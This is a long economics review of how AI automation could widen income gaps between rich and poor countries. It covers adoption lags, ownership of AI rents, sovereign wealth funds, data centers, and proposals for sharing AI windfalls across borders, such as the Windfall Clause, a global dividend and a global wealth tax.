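The others combine into a simple rule. An employer automates a task once a machine costs less than a worker. If the cost of machines relative to wages is ten times higher in a poor country, machines must become ten times cheaper before employers there make the same choice. So

lag = halving time of machine costs × log2(cost disadvantage)

If costs halve every three years, a country with a tenfold disadvantage would lag by about ten years, because a tenfold fall in costs takes about 3.3 halvings. Wages in the Seattle and Lilongwe example differ by a factor of 32.5, so the lag there would be about five halvings, or 15 years. But if robots that build robots cut costs in half every year, a tenfold disadvantage would delay a country by only about 3.3 years.

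A constant lag means a larger gap when growth is faster. Take two countries that are alike except that one is D years behind the other. When both grow at rate g, the leader's income is (1 + g)^D times the follower's:

| Growth per year | 3.3 years behind | 10 years behind | 15 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| 5% | 1.18 | 1.63 | 2.08 |
| 18% | 1.73 | 5.2 | 12 |

At 2 percent annual growth, a country ten years behind the leader is only slightly poorer, with the leader 1.22 times as rich. If the leader's growth rises to 18 percent and the follower's does the same ten years later, the leader becomes 5.2 times as rich, and the ratio then stops rising. Countries that start out poorer for other reasons would have those gaps as well.

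The central scenario assumes a ten-year lag for the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. The length of the lag is a guess informed by measured adoption lags for earlier technologies. After 25 years, these people's average income is about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag. The present value of the shortfall is about $1.2 quadrillion, or about 11 times the world's current annual output of about $110 trillion. Shortening the lag by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion, which is equivalent to saving about 115 million lives under Coefficient Giving's method for comparing income gains with lives saved.

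The comparison is with a hypothetical world in which Malawi automates at the same time as the United States, not with Malawi today. At 18 percent annual growth, having a fifth of the income means being ten years behind, so in this model poor countries still become extremely rich by present standards, but a decade later. That delay would matter a great deal to people who are hungry or sick during it.

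A more serious problem is that the model measures GDP per person. In the equation above, workers receive a share 1 − f of total income, so once machines do 90 percent of the tasks, workers receive 10 percent and the machines' owners receive the rest. If those owners live abroad and pay little local tax, automating Malawi a year earlier would help Malawians much less than the welfare figures imply.

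### What happens after the gap opens

A gap of this kind might not matter if it closed soon afterwards. Coefficient Giving considers four ways growth could continue. In the first, growth stays high everywhere and the gap remains at about fivefold. In the second, the boost from AI fades, and the extra gap closes because poor countries are still getting their boost after the leaders have slowed down. In the third, growth keeps accelerating without limit, and either the gap widens enormously, the leading countries use their advantage to take permanent control, or everyone becomes so rich that income stops mattering. In the fourth, growth remains high everywhere, but poor countries grow faster than the leaders.

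The gap would be brief and minor only if poor countries caught up quickly. Coefficient Giving thinks this would require growth to come mainly from ideas that poor countries can copy for free, whereas in its model the gains come from expensive machines. If the boost to growth fades, the gap closes, but billions of people will have lived for years on much less than they could have had.

The post also answers several objections. One is that most economists expect AI to add far less to growth than 18 percent a year. Coefficient Giving accepts that its scenario is only for people who think full automation is possible, and others can enter lower numbers in its calculator. Its larger concession is that if AI automates cognitive work but robots cannot do physical work, growth levels off much earlier, poor countries can specialize in physical work, and the main argument matters much less.

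Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that a ten-year lag is too short. Many countries never finished adopting electricity or computers, and the few that caught up did so by selling cheap labor, which AI might make impossible. Coefficient Giving agrees that it is probably too optimistic to assume that every country will complete the adoption curve. But AI might shorten the lag, for example by doing the work of the chemical engineers that a Nigerian factory cannot find. Coefficient Giving sees that as a reason for hope but doubts it would outweigh high machine costs, low wages and poor infrastructure. Strict regulation of AI in rich countries could also narrow the gap, though the Gulf states or Russia would be better placed to take advantage of it than Malawi.

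Trade is the largest thing missing from the model. Rapid growth abroad would increase demand for minerals and tourism, but Coefficient Giving does not see why Ethiopia's garment industry would become more competitive once robots can sew. The wage example suggests the industry might survive longer than that implies. While a robot costs $50,000 a year, it does not threaten a worker in Lilongwe who does the same job for $2,000. Once the robot costs less than $2,000, foreign factories can undercut her, but a local employer might also want to buy one. If interest rates and power cuts made robots twice as expensive in Malawi, the country would lose those exports one halving of the robot's price, or about three years, before local employers found it worthwhile to automate.

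### Slower catch-up

Projections for AI that stops well short of full automation are much milder. In the World Bank's most optimistic case for this decade, AI speeds up growth more in advanced economies than in developing ones, but developing countries still grow faster, so they continue to catch up, though more slowly. They would still be better off with AI than without it.

Poorer countries' catch-up was already weakening for reasons other than AI. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) estimates that potential growth in developing economies has fallen from 5.9 percent a year in the 2000s to 4.1 percent now. Its AI scenarios assume equal productivity gains in rich and poor countries, which it calls "especially optimistic" for the poorer group. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an IMF model in which countries differ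 in how much of their economy AI affects, how prepared they are and whether they can get the technology and data. In that model, advanced economies gain disproportionately, and low-income countries probably gain less even if their preparation and access improve.

The World Development Report also says there is a "high probability" that AI will increase inequality between countries. It bases this partly on a projection of how many people will use AI, starting from ChatGPT use. In the baseline, use in low- and middle-income countries grows more than tenfold by 2035, but the gap with high-income countries still widens from 24 to 46 percentage points. By 2055, the gap is projected to narrow to 20 points, slightly less than now, with 95 percent of people in high-income countries and 75 percent in the others using AI. Chatbot use is also a poor guide to how much of an economy's production will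 be automated.

How quickly firms adopt AI probably matters more than which jobs a country has. Using the economist Daron Acemoglu's method, the Bank attributes two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains between rich and poorer countries to lower adoption in poorer countries, and one-third to their having fewer jobs that AI can affect. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) are particularly concerned about countries whose workers' skills fall below a threshold. They recommend making AI cheaper to learn and put into practice there, since access alone is not enough.

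Businesses themselves are more optimistic. In the Bank's survey, firms in six developing countries expected rapid AI progress to raise their productivity by 21 percent over three years, while American firms expected 8 percent. The survey measured expectations rather than results, and it covered only formal businesses with at least five employees, which excludes most workplaces in poor countries.

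### The Next Great Divergence

Countries' incomes diverged enormously after the Industrial Revolution, but many poorer countries have narrowed the gap over the past half-century. *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) announcement of its report *The Next Great Divergence*, warns that AI could undo this progress unless governments act. Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, is more pessimistic in a presentation also titled *The Next Great Divergence*. He thinks AI may help some countries skip stages of development, but that the forces pushing countries apart will probably be stronger.

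One of the two gaps UNDP describes is in capability, meaning that richer countries can use AI better. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people in some high-income economies already use AI tools, compared with about 5 percent in many low-income countries. Cost is one reason. *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, a Center for Global Development blog post linked to the UNDP project, reports that fixed broadband costs 31 percent of average monthly income in low-income countries and 1 percent in high-income ones.

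UNDP also estimates that nearly 70 percent of AI users live in developing countries. This is compatible with a large gap, because most of the world's people live in those countries too, and the figure doesn't measure how productively they use AI. The agency's regional figures also combine very different countries. It expects AI to add about 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes China, which builds frontier AI, and Afghanistan, which has hardly any part in it.

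Poorer countries are less able to cope when AI takes jobs (the vulnerability gap). Schellekens mentions Vietnam and the Philippines, whose workers could lose jobs while their governments lack the money to support and retrain them. Job losses could do serious damage there even if AI displaced a smaller share of workers than in Germany. Retraining would help less and less as machines also took over the jobs people had retrained for. Under full automation, a government would need a lasting source of money other than wage taxes to support people who could no longer earn a living.

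## The case that ownership of AI decides who gains

Owning some of the AI would give a government income that does not depend on wages. If AI takes over people's work, the income from that work still goes to someone, so a country that owned enough AI could do well without building any. One of the oldest models in trade theory supports this view and also gives a surprising result about wages.

### Wages converge, but incomes don't

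The Heckscher-Ohlin model explains trade by what each country has in abundance. Bangladesh has many workers with little formal education and exports T-shirts, while Taiwan has many engineers and exports chips. The simplest version of the model divides the world into a North with plenty of skilled labor and a South with plenty of unskilled labor. "Skilled" here means formally educated, since sewing a shirt also takes skill.

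Both regions use the same technology and trade freely, so the prices of goods determine wages. Suppose a batch of shirts takes four hours of unskilled work and one hour of skilled work and sells for $14. A piece of software takes one hour of unskilled work and four hours of skilled work and sells for $26. Producers of both goods break even only if unskilled workers earn $2 an hour and skilled workers earn $6. As long as each region makes some of both goods, wages for the same kind of work are equal everywhere. The North is richer only because a larger share of its workers are skilled. If 70 percent of Northern workers and 10 percent of Southern workers are skilled, average pay is $4.80 an hour in the North and $2.40 in the South.

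Now suppose AI can do skilled but not unskilled work. Skilled work becomes plentiful and its price falls, while the price of unskilled work rises because it is relatively scarce. In the extreme case, a Northern programmer earns no more than a Southern garment worker. If both earn $3 an hour, average pay has fallen by more than a third in the North and risen by a quarter in the South. Wages in rich and poor countries have converged completely, but educated workers in both earn less than before.

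But employers now pay for AI instead of skilled workers, and much of that money may become AI rents. One 2026 application of the model gives the North 80 percent of these rents and the South 20 percent. This is generous to the South, which currently owns a low single-digit percentage of the world's AI capital. If four-fifths of the world's people live in the South and AI rents equal all wages combined, rents come to $12 per hour worked in the North and $0.75 in the South. Adding wages of $3 brings total income to $15 in the North and $3.75 in the South. Southern incomes are 56 percent higher than before AI, but Northern incomes have gone from twice as high as Southern incomes to four times as high.

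### How much would the South have to own?

In the 2026 application, the South would need about two-thirds of the world's AI rents to keep the gap from widening, because it has many more people to share them. If the South owned half of the rents, a Southerner would receive a quarter as much as a Northerner.

Equal wages make up for some of this. In the example above, where rents are only as large as wages, the South would need 53 percent. But as AI rents become much larger than wages, the threshold approaches

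p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × g)

where p is the South's share of the world's population and g is the ratio of Northern to Southern income before AI. With p at 0.8 and g at 2, the result is two-thirds.

In the formula, the threshold also depends on how unequal the world was before AI. If Northerners were already five times as rich as Southerners, the South would need to own only 44 percent, because it takes a smaller share to keep a large gap from growing than a small one. The exact figure of two-thirds should therefore not be taken too seriously, but even 44 percent is many times what the South owns now.

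The wage result is less certain. Differences in skills explain only about half of the income gap between countries, and a Malawian bricklayer earns far less than a Canadian one doing the same work. The model also assumes that AI replaces skilled workers. If AI mostly makes them more productive, their wages could rise, and the North would gain from both wages and rents. If robots replace unskilled workers first, wages could move in the opposite direction, as in the IMF model of robots and investment. Under full automation, machines would replace both groups, so wages would matter less and ownership more.

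Rents from owning AI might also disappear. If the supply of AI workers were unlimited and their suppliers competed hard, the price would fall to the cost of running them, which is mostly electricity. Users would then receive the gains, whoever owned the models. The argument that ownership decides who gains therefore depends on AI rents lasting, which is far from certain.

The model is also static, so nobody in it saves, invests or learns a new trade. The economist Trammell expects that once capital can fully replace labor, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were wealthiest at the transition or to their heirs, especially those who save the most and invest for the long run. He expects this unless there is a global and highly progressive tax on capital. Countries that enter the transition with few assets would then have little chance to catch up, because they could no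 longer save out of wages.

### Buying shares in other countries' companies

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a country in which foreigners own part of the AI and take their share of the earnings abroad. For the country's residents, this is equivalent to an autonomous AI keeping those earnings. The model leaves out what residents might earn from AI they own in other countries, although a stake in foreign AI is probably the easiest kind of ownership to acquire for a country that does not build frontier AI, provided it has money.

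A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that belongs to a state. Norway's holds shares in thousands of foreign companies, including the large American technology companies. Gulf states have also bought stakes in privately held AI developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX, for example, invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic. Such a fund needs competent managers but no chip factories or AI researchers.

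How much a sovereign wealth fund can do for people depends on its size and on how many people share it. Norway's fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, and the government aims to spend about 3 percent of it a year, the real return it expects. The table applies that rate to Norway's fund, to a fund of the same size in Zambia, and to a fund Zambia might conceivably build by saving $1 billion a year for 20 years at a 3 percent real return.

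| | Size of fund | Income per year | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (5.6 million people) | $2 trillion | $60 billion | $10,700 |
| Zambia (22 million people), same fund | $2 trillion | $60 billion | $2,700 |
| Zambia, after 20 years of saving | $27 billion | $0.8 billion | $37 |

Zambia could pay every resident more than its economy now produces per person if it had Norway's fund, but only about 10 cents a day from a fund it could build itself, and less if the population keeps growing. Even saving $1 billion a year would be very hard for a government that defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020. It would have to take the money from clinics and schools, or borrow it at an interest rate that would probably exceed the return on the shares.

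An AI boom would do little to change this. If a quarter of each fund were in AI companies and those shares rose tenfold, each fund would be worth 3.25 times as much. Norwegians could then receive about $35,000 each a year and Zambians about $120. Proposals for a fund owned by all of humanity are meant to address this problem by giving poor countries a share they did not have to save for.

For countries that can afford it, a fund that owns shares in AI companies is better understood as insurance than as a bargain. Share prices already reflect investors' expectation that these companies will make a lot of money, so a fund that buys today will earn unusually high returns only if AI turns out to be more profitable than the market expects. That may well be when its citizens' labor loses the most value, so the fund would pay out when they needed it.

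The insurance also carries political risk, since the companies' home government can freeze or seize foreigners' shares. Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, model a world in which holding foreign assets costs more the further apart two countries are politically. The cost rises with the square of the amount held. Welfare losses grow more than proportionally as tensions rise, and they are larger in economies that lag in AI, which need foreign capital and technology to catch up. The model covers bonds held by households, but the concern also applies to shares held by a state. Most sovereign fund investment in AI goes to the United States, so its value depends partly on good relations with Washington.

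### Chips, minerals and models

A country can also earn AI rents by supplying something that AI companies need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Many middle powers, meaning countries with money and skilled people but no frontier AI company, hope to do this. The most successful examples are in chips. Toledo and Montes-Rojas say the essential semiconductor supply chains are concentrated in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Companies there can charge high prices because few others can do the same work.

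All four are rich, and their companies took decades to acquire their skills. A single advanced chip factory costs more than $10 billion. A country can also host such a company without owning it. Foreigners hold most of the shares in TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, so Taiwan receives high wages and tax revenue, but much of the profit belongs to investors elsewhere. Poorer countries, such as Vietnam, mostly assemble and test chips, which brings in more wages than rents. Robots could eventually take over that work too.

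Political rivalry can help countries in the middle for a while. Vietnam, Mexico and India have attracted supply chains that American companies moved out of China. In Toledo and Montes-Rojas' model, countries that connect rival blocs gain most when the blocs are partly separated. The advantage shrinks if the blocs separate almost completely, because less trade and investment remains to connect. Being useful to both Washington and Beijing therefore works only while both tolerate it.

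Minerals require less money at the start, because foreign mining companies will usually pay for the mine. The government earns royalties, taxes and perhaps dividends from a stake in it. This is a strong position in theory, because in Korinek and Stiglitz's model the long-run gains from automation can go to whoever owns a resource in fixed supply. But new technology can provide a substitute for the resource. Botswana used its diamond revenue better than most mineral exporters did, and it is now in trouble partly because laboratories can make diamonds cheaply. Better AI might also speed up the search for substitutes for cobalt or lithium.

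Building its own models is a poor way for a low-income country to earn rents. Frontier models cost far too much, and even the second-tier developers are in wealthy countries. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing taxes on AI use, cites Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. A cheaper local model may still be worth having if it works in a neglected language or lets a ministry avoid paying a foreign supplier, but it wouldn't bring in income from abroad. The World Bank advises countries to make sure their national systems work with several AI providers. This wouldn't earn rents either, but it would make it harder for a single supplier to overcharge them.

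### Why hosting a data center earns so little

Foreign investment in data centers exceeded $310 billion worldwide in 2025, and Armenia is installing 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion investment. But cheap electricity gives a country only a small advantage in supplying computing power. In the World Bank working paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) calculates the cost of doing so from 85 countries. Hardware makes up about 90 percent of the cost, and its price is much the same everywhere.

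Of every $100 in computing costs, about $90 pays for hardware, nearly all of which a country like Armenia would import. The remaining $10 or so pays for electricity and the building. If a foreign company owns the data center, the host country earns part of that $10, plus a few salaries and whatever tax it collects. These payments are mostly fixed. If the AI running on the chips becomes ten times as valuable, it uses no more electricity, and the extra income goes to the owners of the chips and models. The host could lose money if it sells the center subsidized power.

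A government could ask for a share of the revenue instead of a fixed rent, but it would have little bargaining power. Production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, so the company could go elsewhere without losing much. Companies also consider more than cost. Lokshin finds that Kyrgyzstan could supply computing power more cheaply than any other country in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data-center capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centers. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract much more, although their costs are only average. Customers want to know that a country will protect their data, keep its regulations stable and honor its power contracts. When the model includes customers' distrust, developing countries lose nearly all their potential sales to the rich countries of the OECD.

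The country could instead own the chips and rent them out. It would receive much more of the income, but it would also have to finance the chips, which are the expensive part. According to Lokshin, a local operator pays an extra $0.29 for each hour a chip runs if its cost of capital is 10 percentage points higher than a large American company's. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest countries. AI hardware also loses around 40 percent of its value each year by Toledo and Montes-Rojas' figures, so $1 billion of chips would be worth about $216 million after three years. Saudi Arabia can afford that risk much more easily than Kyrgyzstan can.

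A country may have other reasons to host a data center, such as keeping hospital records within its borders or giving a power company a reliable customer, but these benefits don't give it much of the AI rents.

### Rents that need no workers

A country that obtained a large share of AI rents would still have to distribute them. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares an economy whose AI belongs to foreigners with one whose AI belongs to residents. Household wealth inequality is higher under resident ownership, because the rents go to a few rich residents instead of leaving the country. But the government can tax those residents, and in the simulation a 5 percent wealth tax lowers inequality to about the level under foreign ownership.

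A government that received the money might not share it. Many countries with a lot of oil or minerals have grown slowly and been badly governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Argument attributes this to elites that can live off resource rents and so have no incentive to build the institutions that make everyone else prosperous.

Full automation would strengthen that effect. Suppose a government taxes wages at 25 percent and spends $1 billion on schools and clinics. If the spending raises people's earnings by $5 billion, the government gets back $1.25 billion and has a selfish reason to spend the money. If machines do most of the work and earnings rise by only $500 million, the government gets back $125 million. It would then fund schools and clinics only if it cared about people or feared them.

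Citizens might also pose less of a threat to their rulers. Zambia's copper miners could halt most of the country's exports by striking, and its trade unions helped end one-party rule in 1991. Miners would not have that power if robots ran the mines. The Argument adds that a group that seized power would capture vast wealth while everyone outside it got nothing, which could lead to repeated coups and mass killing. Income from a foreign share portfolio could have the same effect, since it needs even fewer local workers than a mine does.

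Well-run funds are evidence that none of this is inevitable. Norway saves its oil revenue and draws on it for public services through an ordinary democratic budget. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But both had elections and working courts before they had much oil. They show that good institutions can survive large rents, but not whether a country without such institutions could manage the rents as well.

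The Gulf monarchies are a better test, because their rulers don't depend on voters or on taxing wages, yet they have given their citizens a high standard of living. But most people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreign workers, who receive much less. Rulers there may also be generous partly because discontented citizens could overthrow them, and automated police and soldiers would make an overthrow harder.

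Timor-Leste may be the most encouraging case for poor countries. In 2005, three years after independence and six years after militias destroyed much of the country, it set up a petroleum fund modeled on Norway's. The fund publishes regular accounts and holds roughly $18 billion, or about $13,000 per resident. Governments have repeatedly withdrawn more than the fund can sustain, and it could run out in the 2030s, but they have spent most of the money openly, through a budget that parliament votes on. In Malaysia, a much richer country, officials and their associates stole billions of dollars from the state fund 1MDB.

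## Proposals to share the AI windfall across borders

Zambia cannot save enough to buy a meaningful share of the world's AI, but other people could give it one. Windfall sharing is any arrangement that passes part of exceptional AI gains to people outside the AI-building countries. It could do a lot of good even if the givers gave little. One percent of world output is about $1.1 trillion a year, or $134 for each of 8.2 billion people. An American on $70,000 a year would hardly notice $134, but it would raise the income of a Malawian living on $500 by more than a quarter.

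If AI makes American companies immensely profitable, the US government can tax them. But taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, as O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues point out in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). For example, a garment worker in Dhaka who loses her job to a robot in Ohio would have no claim on that revenue.

In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues that everyone should have a claim on AI's gains, because AI companies built their models on public data and the accumulated knowledge of humanity. Yelizarova suggests giving the companies the copyright exemptions they want in exchange for an income for everyone else. It is hard to work out from this argument how much each person should receive. If payment depended on contribution, a Malian herder who has never written anything online would receive less than an American novelist. The argument from need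 is simpler, since a dollar helps the herder much more than it helps the novelist.

Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, doubt that sharing can wait until the gains arrive. By then, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to refuse, and people whose work is no longer needed may be too weak to make them share. They prefer to spread skills and income-producing assets early, as the United States did when it gave Second World War veterans education and cheap loans. The assets would matter more under full automation, because skills would then earn little.

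### Pledging profits in advance

A company that signed the Windfall Clause would promise, in a binding contract, to donate part of its profits if they became enormous. The money would go to a separate organization, the distributor, which would spend it for the common good and could sue if the company did not pay. Under an illustrative schedule from O'Keefe and colleagues, the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output. It donates 1 percent of any profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. The table applies this schedule to today's world output of about $110 trillion.

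| Company's yearly profit | Share of world output | Amount owed | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 billion | 0.1% | $0 | $0 |
| $1.1 trillion | 1% | $9.9 billion | $1.20 |
| $2.2 trillion | 2% | $230 billion | $28 |
| $5.5 trillion | 5% | $890 billion | $109 |
| $11 trillion | 10% | $2 trillion | $243 |

A single company would have to earn roughly $6.5 trillion a year before the clause produced $134 per person. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, which is about 0.06 percent of world output when annualized. Anthropic would have owed nothing even if all of that had been profit, and it made an operating loss. Older companies such as Alphabet and Nvidia have already passed the first threshold, but they would owe little at their present profits. A company with profits of $150 billion would owe $400 million, or 5 cents per person.

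The schedule also depends on profits being concentrated in one company. If a single company made profits equal to 9 percent of world output, it would owe about $1.8 trillion. If ten companies split the same profits equally, they would owe only $88 billion in total. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for a world in which a few companies capture nearly all the gains, and they recommend other policies if that doesn't happen.

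Directors of an American company must act in its interest, so it is unclear whether they may promise to give away half of its future profits. O'Keefe and colleagues think they may, because the expected cost is small. In their example, a company has a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. After discounting at 10 percent a year, the promise costs about $650 million today, which is 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might find it easier to recruit idealistic researchers, and governments might be less inclined to seize its assets.

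By the same calculation, companies may become less willing to sign as a windfall gets closer. If the company had a 20 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year starting in ten years, the promise would cost about $340 billion, which is hard to justify as public relations. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that time is running out.

OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped these limits when it reorganized in 2025, though the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure obliged it to give away profits above a threshold.

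### A dividend for everyone

Yelizarova, who helped start research at the Windfall Trust, an organization that works on sharing AI's gains, proposes regular payments to everyone in the world. A global fund would hold and invest the money. Payments would begin with the poorest communities and expand as the fund grew.

A given sum can do much more if it goes to the poorest people first. Dennis and colleagues put the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million. If they received the whole $1.1 trillion, each would get about $1,570 a year, or $4.30 a day. That is twice the World Bank's extreme poverty line at the time, $2.15 a day.

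The best-known precedent is Alaska's yearly oil dividend, typically between $1,000 and $2,000 per resident. Alaskans have no firm right to it. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians protects its members' payments better. It pays them $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, tribal law guarantees the payments, and children's shares stay in a trust until they grow up.

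Both precedents show that direct payments can work, but neither shares money with outsiders. Alaska, for example, doesn't share its oil money with other states or countries. A global dividend would also cost far more. Paying $1,000 a year to 8.2 billion people would take $8.2 trillion a year, or about 7.5 percent of world output.

Yelizarova considers several possible sources of funding. Governments could tax AI profits or capital income and pass on part of the revenue. AI suppliers could require large companies that automate many jobs to pay into the fund to keep access to the best models. That would work only if every supplier imposed the charge, because any supplier that waived it could win the others' customers. Employers could also avoid the charge by switching to an open-weight model.

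The fund could instead own shares in AI companies and chipmakers and pay out the dividends. Dennis and colleagues point out that the shares would be a kind of insurance, as they would be in a national wealth fund. The fund might not have to buy them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could donate bonds to a charity, and that these would turn into shares only if the company earned windfall profits. The company would pay nothing if those profits never came. If they did, its other shareholders would own a slightly smaller part of a very large business.

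A small stake would not pay a meaningful dividend. Suppose companies worth $20 trillion gave a global fund 5 percent of their shares. The fund would own $1 trillion, and if it spent 3 percent a year, as Norway aims to, each person in the world would receive $3.66 a year. Even if the shares rose tenfold, the dividend would be only about $37. Companies also have more reason to give shares to their own government than to the world. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* mentions reports that OpenAI offered the Trump administration a 5 percent stake.

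### Sharing chips, access and know-how

Companies and governments could also share AI itself, by giving poorer countries chips and training data, teaching engineers or subsidizing the use of leading models. This kind of sharing doesn't have to wait for profits to reach a threshold, so it can start now, and some already has. In 2024 the US government announced a $100 million partnership to expand access to AI in developing countries, or less than 2 cents per person there.

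Subsidized access would have helped in early 2025, when Dennis and colleagues made their calculations. Having a leading model read a million tokens (word fragments) and write another million cost about $18, which was 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, so the need for a subsidy may shrink. Charging Ethiopians less than Americans is also difficult, because Americans can disguise their location and buy at the Ethiopian price.

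Chips and know-how would do more for a country's independence, but each is of limited use alone. An Ethiopian university with a thousand donated chips also needs reliable power, a fast connection and people who can train models. AI hardware loses most of its value within three years, so donors would have to keep replacing it. Technology that helps a laboratory design vaccines could also help someone design a weapon. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, therefore proposes combining money and technology with rules to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

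A supplier that provides access over the internet can easily enforce such rules by cutting off anyone who breaks them. It can also cut off countries for political reasons, such as how they vote at the United Nations. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that came to rely on shared AI and then lost it could end up worse off than before. Chips inside the country are harder to take back. They could also earn an income if foreigners wanted to rent them, whereas free access to a model does not give people money for food.

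### Taxing the world's richest people

The World Inequality Lab's plan is much larger and does not depend on AI. The Global Justice Project's *How to Get There* (2026) describes a Global Justice Fund that would tax the wealth and income of roughly the richest 1 percent of the world's population, on top of national taxes. The fund would handle an average of 8 to 10 percent of world GDP a year between 2026 and 2060. Development aid and all international organizations together now receive less than 0.4 percent.

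The fund would invest nearly two-thirds of its money in the first decade. By 2035, it would own about a tenth of the world's capital, and income from these investments would gradually replace the taxes. Investment income is projected to be 5.8 percent of world GDP in 2050, which implies that the fund would earn almost 10 percent a year on its assets before reinvesting anything. That looks optimistic next to the 3 percent that Norway expects after inflation, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

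Every country would receive the same amount per inhabitant. The payment would peak at about 1,900 euros a year in the 2030s, adjusted for differences in prices between countries. Of that, 850 euros would go to climate investment, 630 to health and 420 to education. Sub-Saharan Africa now spends 322 euros per person on health and education combined, so the payment would allow it to spend more than four times as much. Governments would receive the money and would have to show results on emissions, schooling, health and inequality to keep getting it.

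The plan would suit a post-labor world well. Nobody would have to work out which profits came from AI, because a wealth tax applies to a shareholder's fortune whatever its source. The fund's assets would also become more valuable, because under full automation nearly all income goes to the owners of capital and scarce resources. A tenth of the world's capital might then bring in close to a tenth of world output, which would be around $1,300 per person even if output were no higher than today's.

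Getting governments to agree would be difficult. The taxes would initially need to raise more than a tenth of world GDP a year, and the United States, where nearly a third of the world's billionaires live, would have to help collect them. The Global Justice Project calculates that 85 to 95 percent of people in the global North would gain income, but it still expects fierce opposition. The schedule starts in 2026, but no such tax exists yet.

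### What Plan A offers other countries

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from the summer of 2026, describes Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The authors recommend this plan rather than predict it, and think something like it has a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the lead author says the agreement would begin with those two countries and eventually include every country with a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain.

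Other countries would follow the rules and get data centers, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Hosting the data centers could also make these countries targets. In the interview, the lead author suggests that the United States build some in Mongolia and China build some in Canada, so that if the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's data centers without starting a world war.

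The money would come from fees for permits to use computing power and robots. According to Benzinga, the US government would pay every American adult $45,000 in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. It would also pay an average of $1,200 a year to each of about 4 billion adults outside the United States and China, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China would not need the money because it would be having a similar boom. Astral Codex Ten gives different figures for Americans, starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035.

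This is very generous by today's standards. Paying 4 billion people $1,200 a year would cost $4.8 trillion, close to the US federal government's annual tax revenue. But an American would receive about 38 times as much as a Nigerian at the start, and 100 times as much by 2035. US GDP per person is now only about ten times the average for all countries except the US and China. The plan would make Nigerians far richer in absolute terms but leave them further behind Americans than they are now.

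A reader explains in a comment under *Job-Less Utopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the authors made the foreign payment smaller only because a larger one seemed implausible. Even in a scenario written to show the United States making only good decisions, they found it harder to imagine the country paying Nigerians as much as Americans than agreeing with China on inspections of every large data center.

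Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that other countries would bargain rather than wait for a gesture. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make things the agreement depends on, and they would demand technology, security guarantees and a share of the industry's profits. That seems right, and bargaining would probably get them better terms, but it would not help Mali, which has no chip factory to use as leverage.

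### What rich countries have promised before

For more than half a century, rich countries have had a target of giving 0.7 percent of their national income as aid. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 countries exceeded it in 2023. In 2024 they gave about 0.33 percent on average, roughly $210 billion in total. One percent of world output would be five times that total.

Aid has since fallen, even as the value of American AI companies has risen sharply. The United States, which had been the largest donor, cancelled more than 80 percent of its aid agency's programs in early 2025 and closed the agency that summer. Britain is lowering its aid in steps from 0.5 percent of national income in 2025 to 0.3 percent in 2027. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles aid statistics, expected total aid to drop by 9 to 17 percent in 2025.

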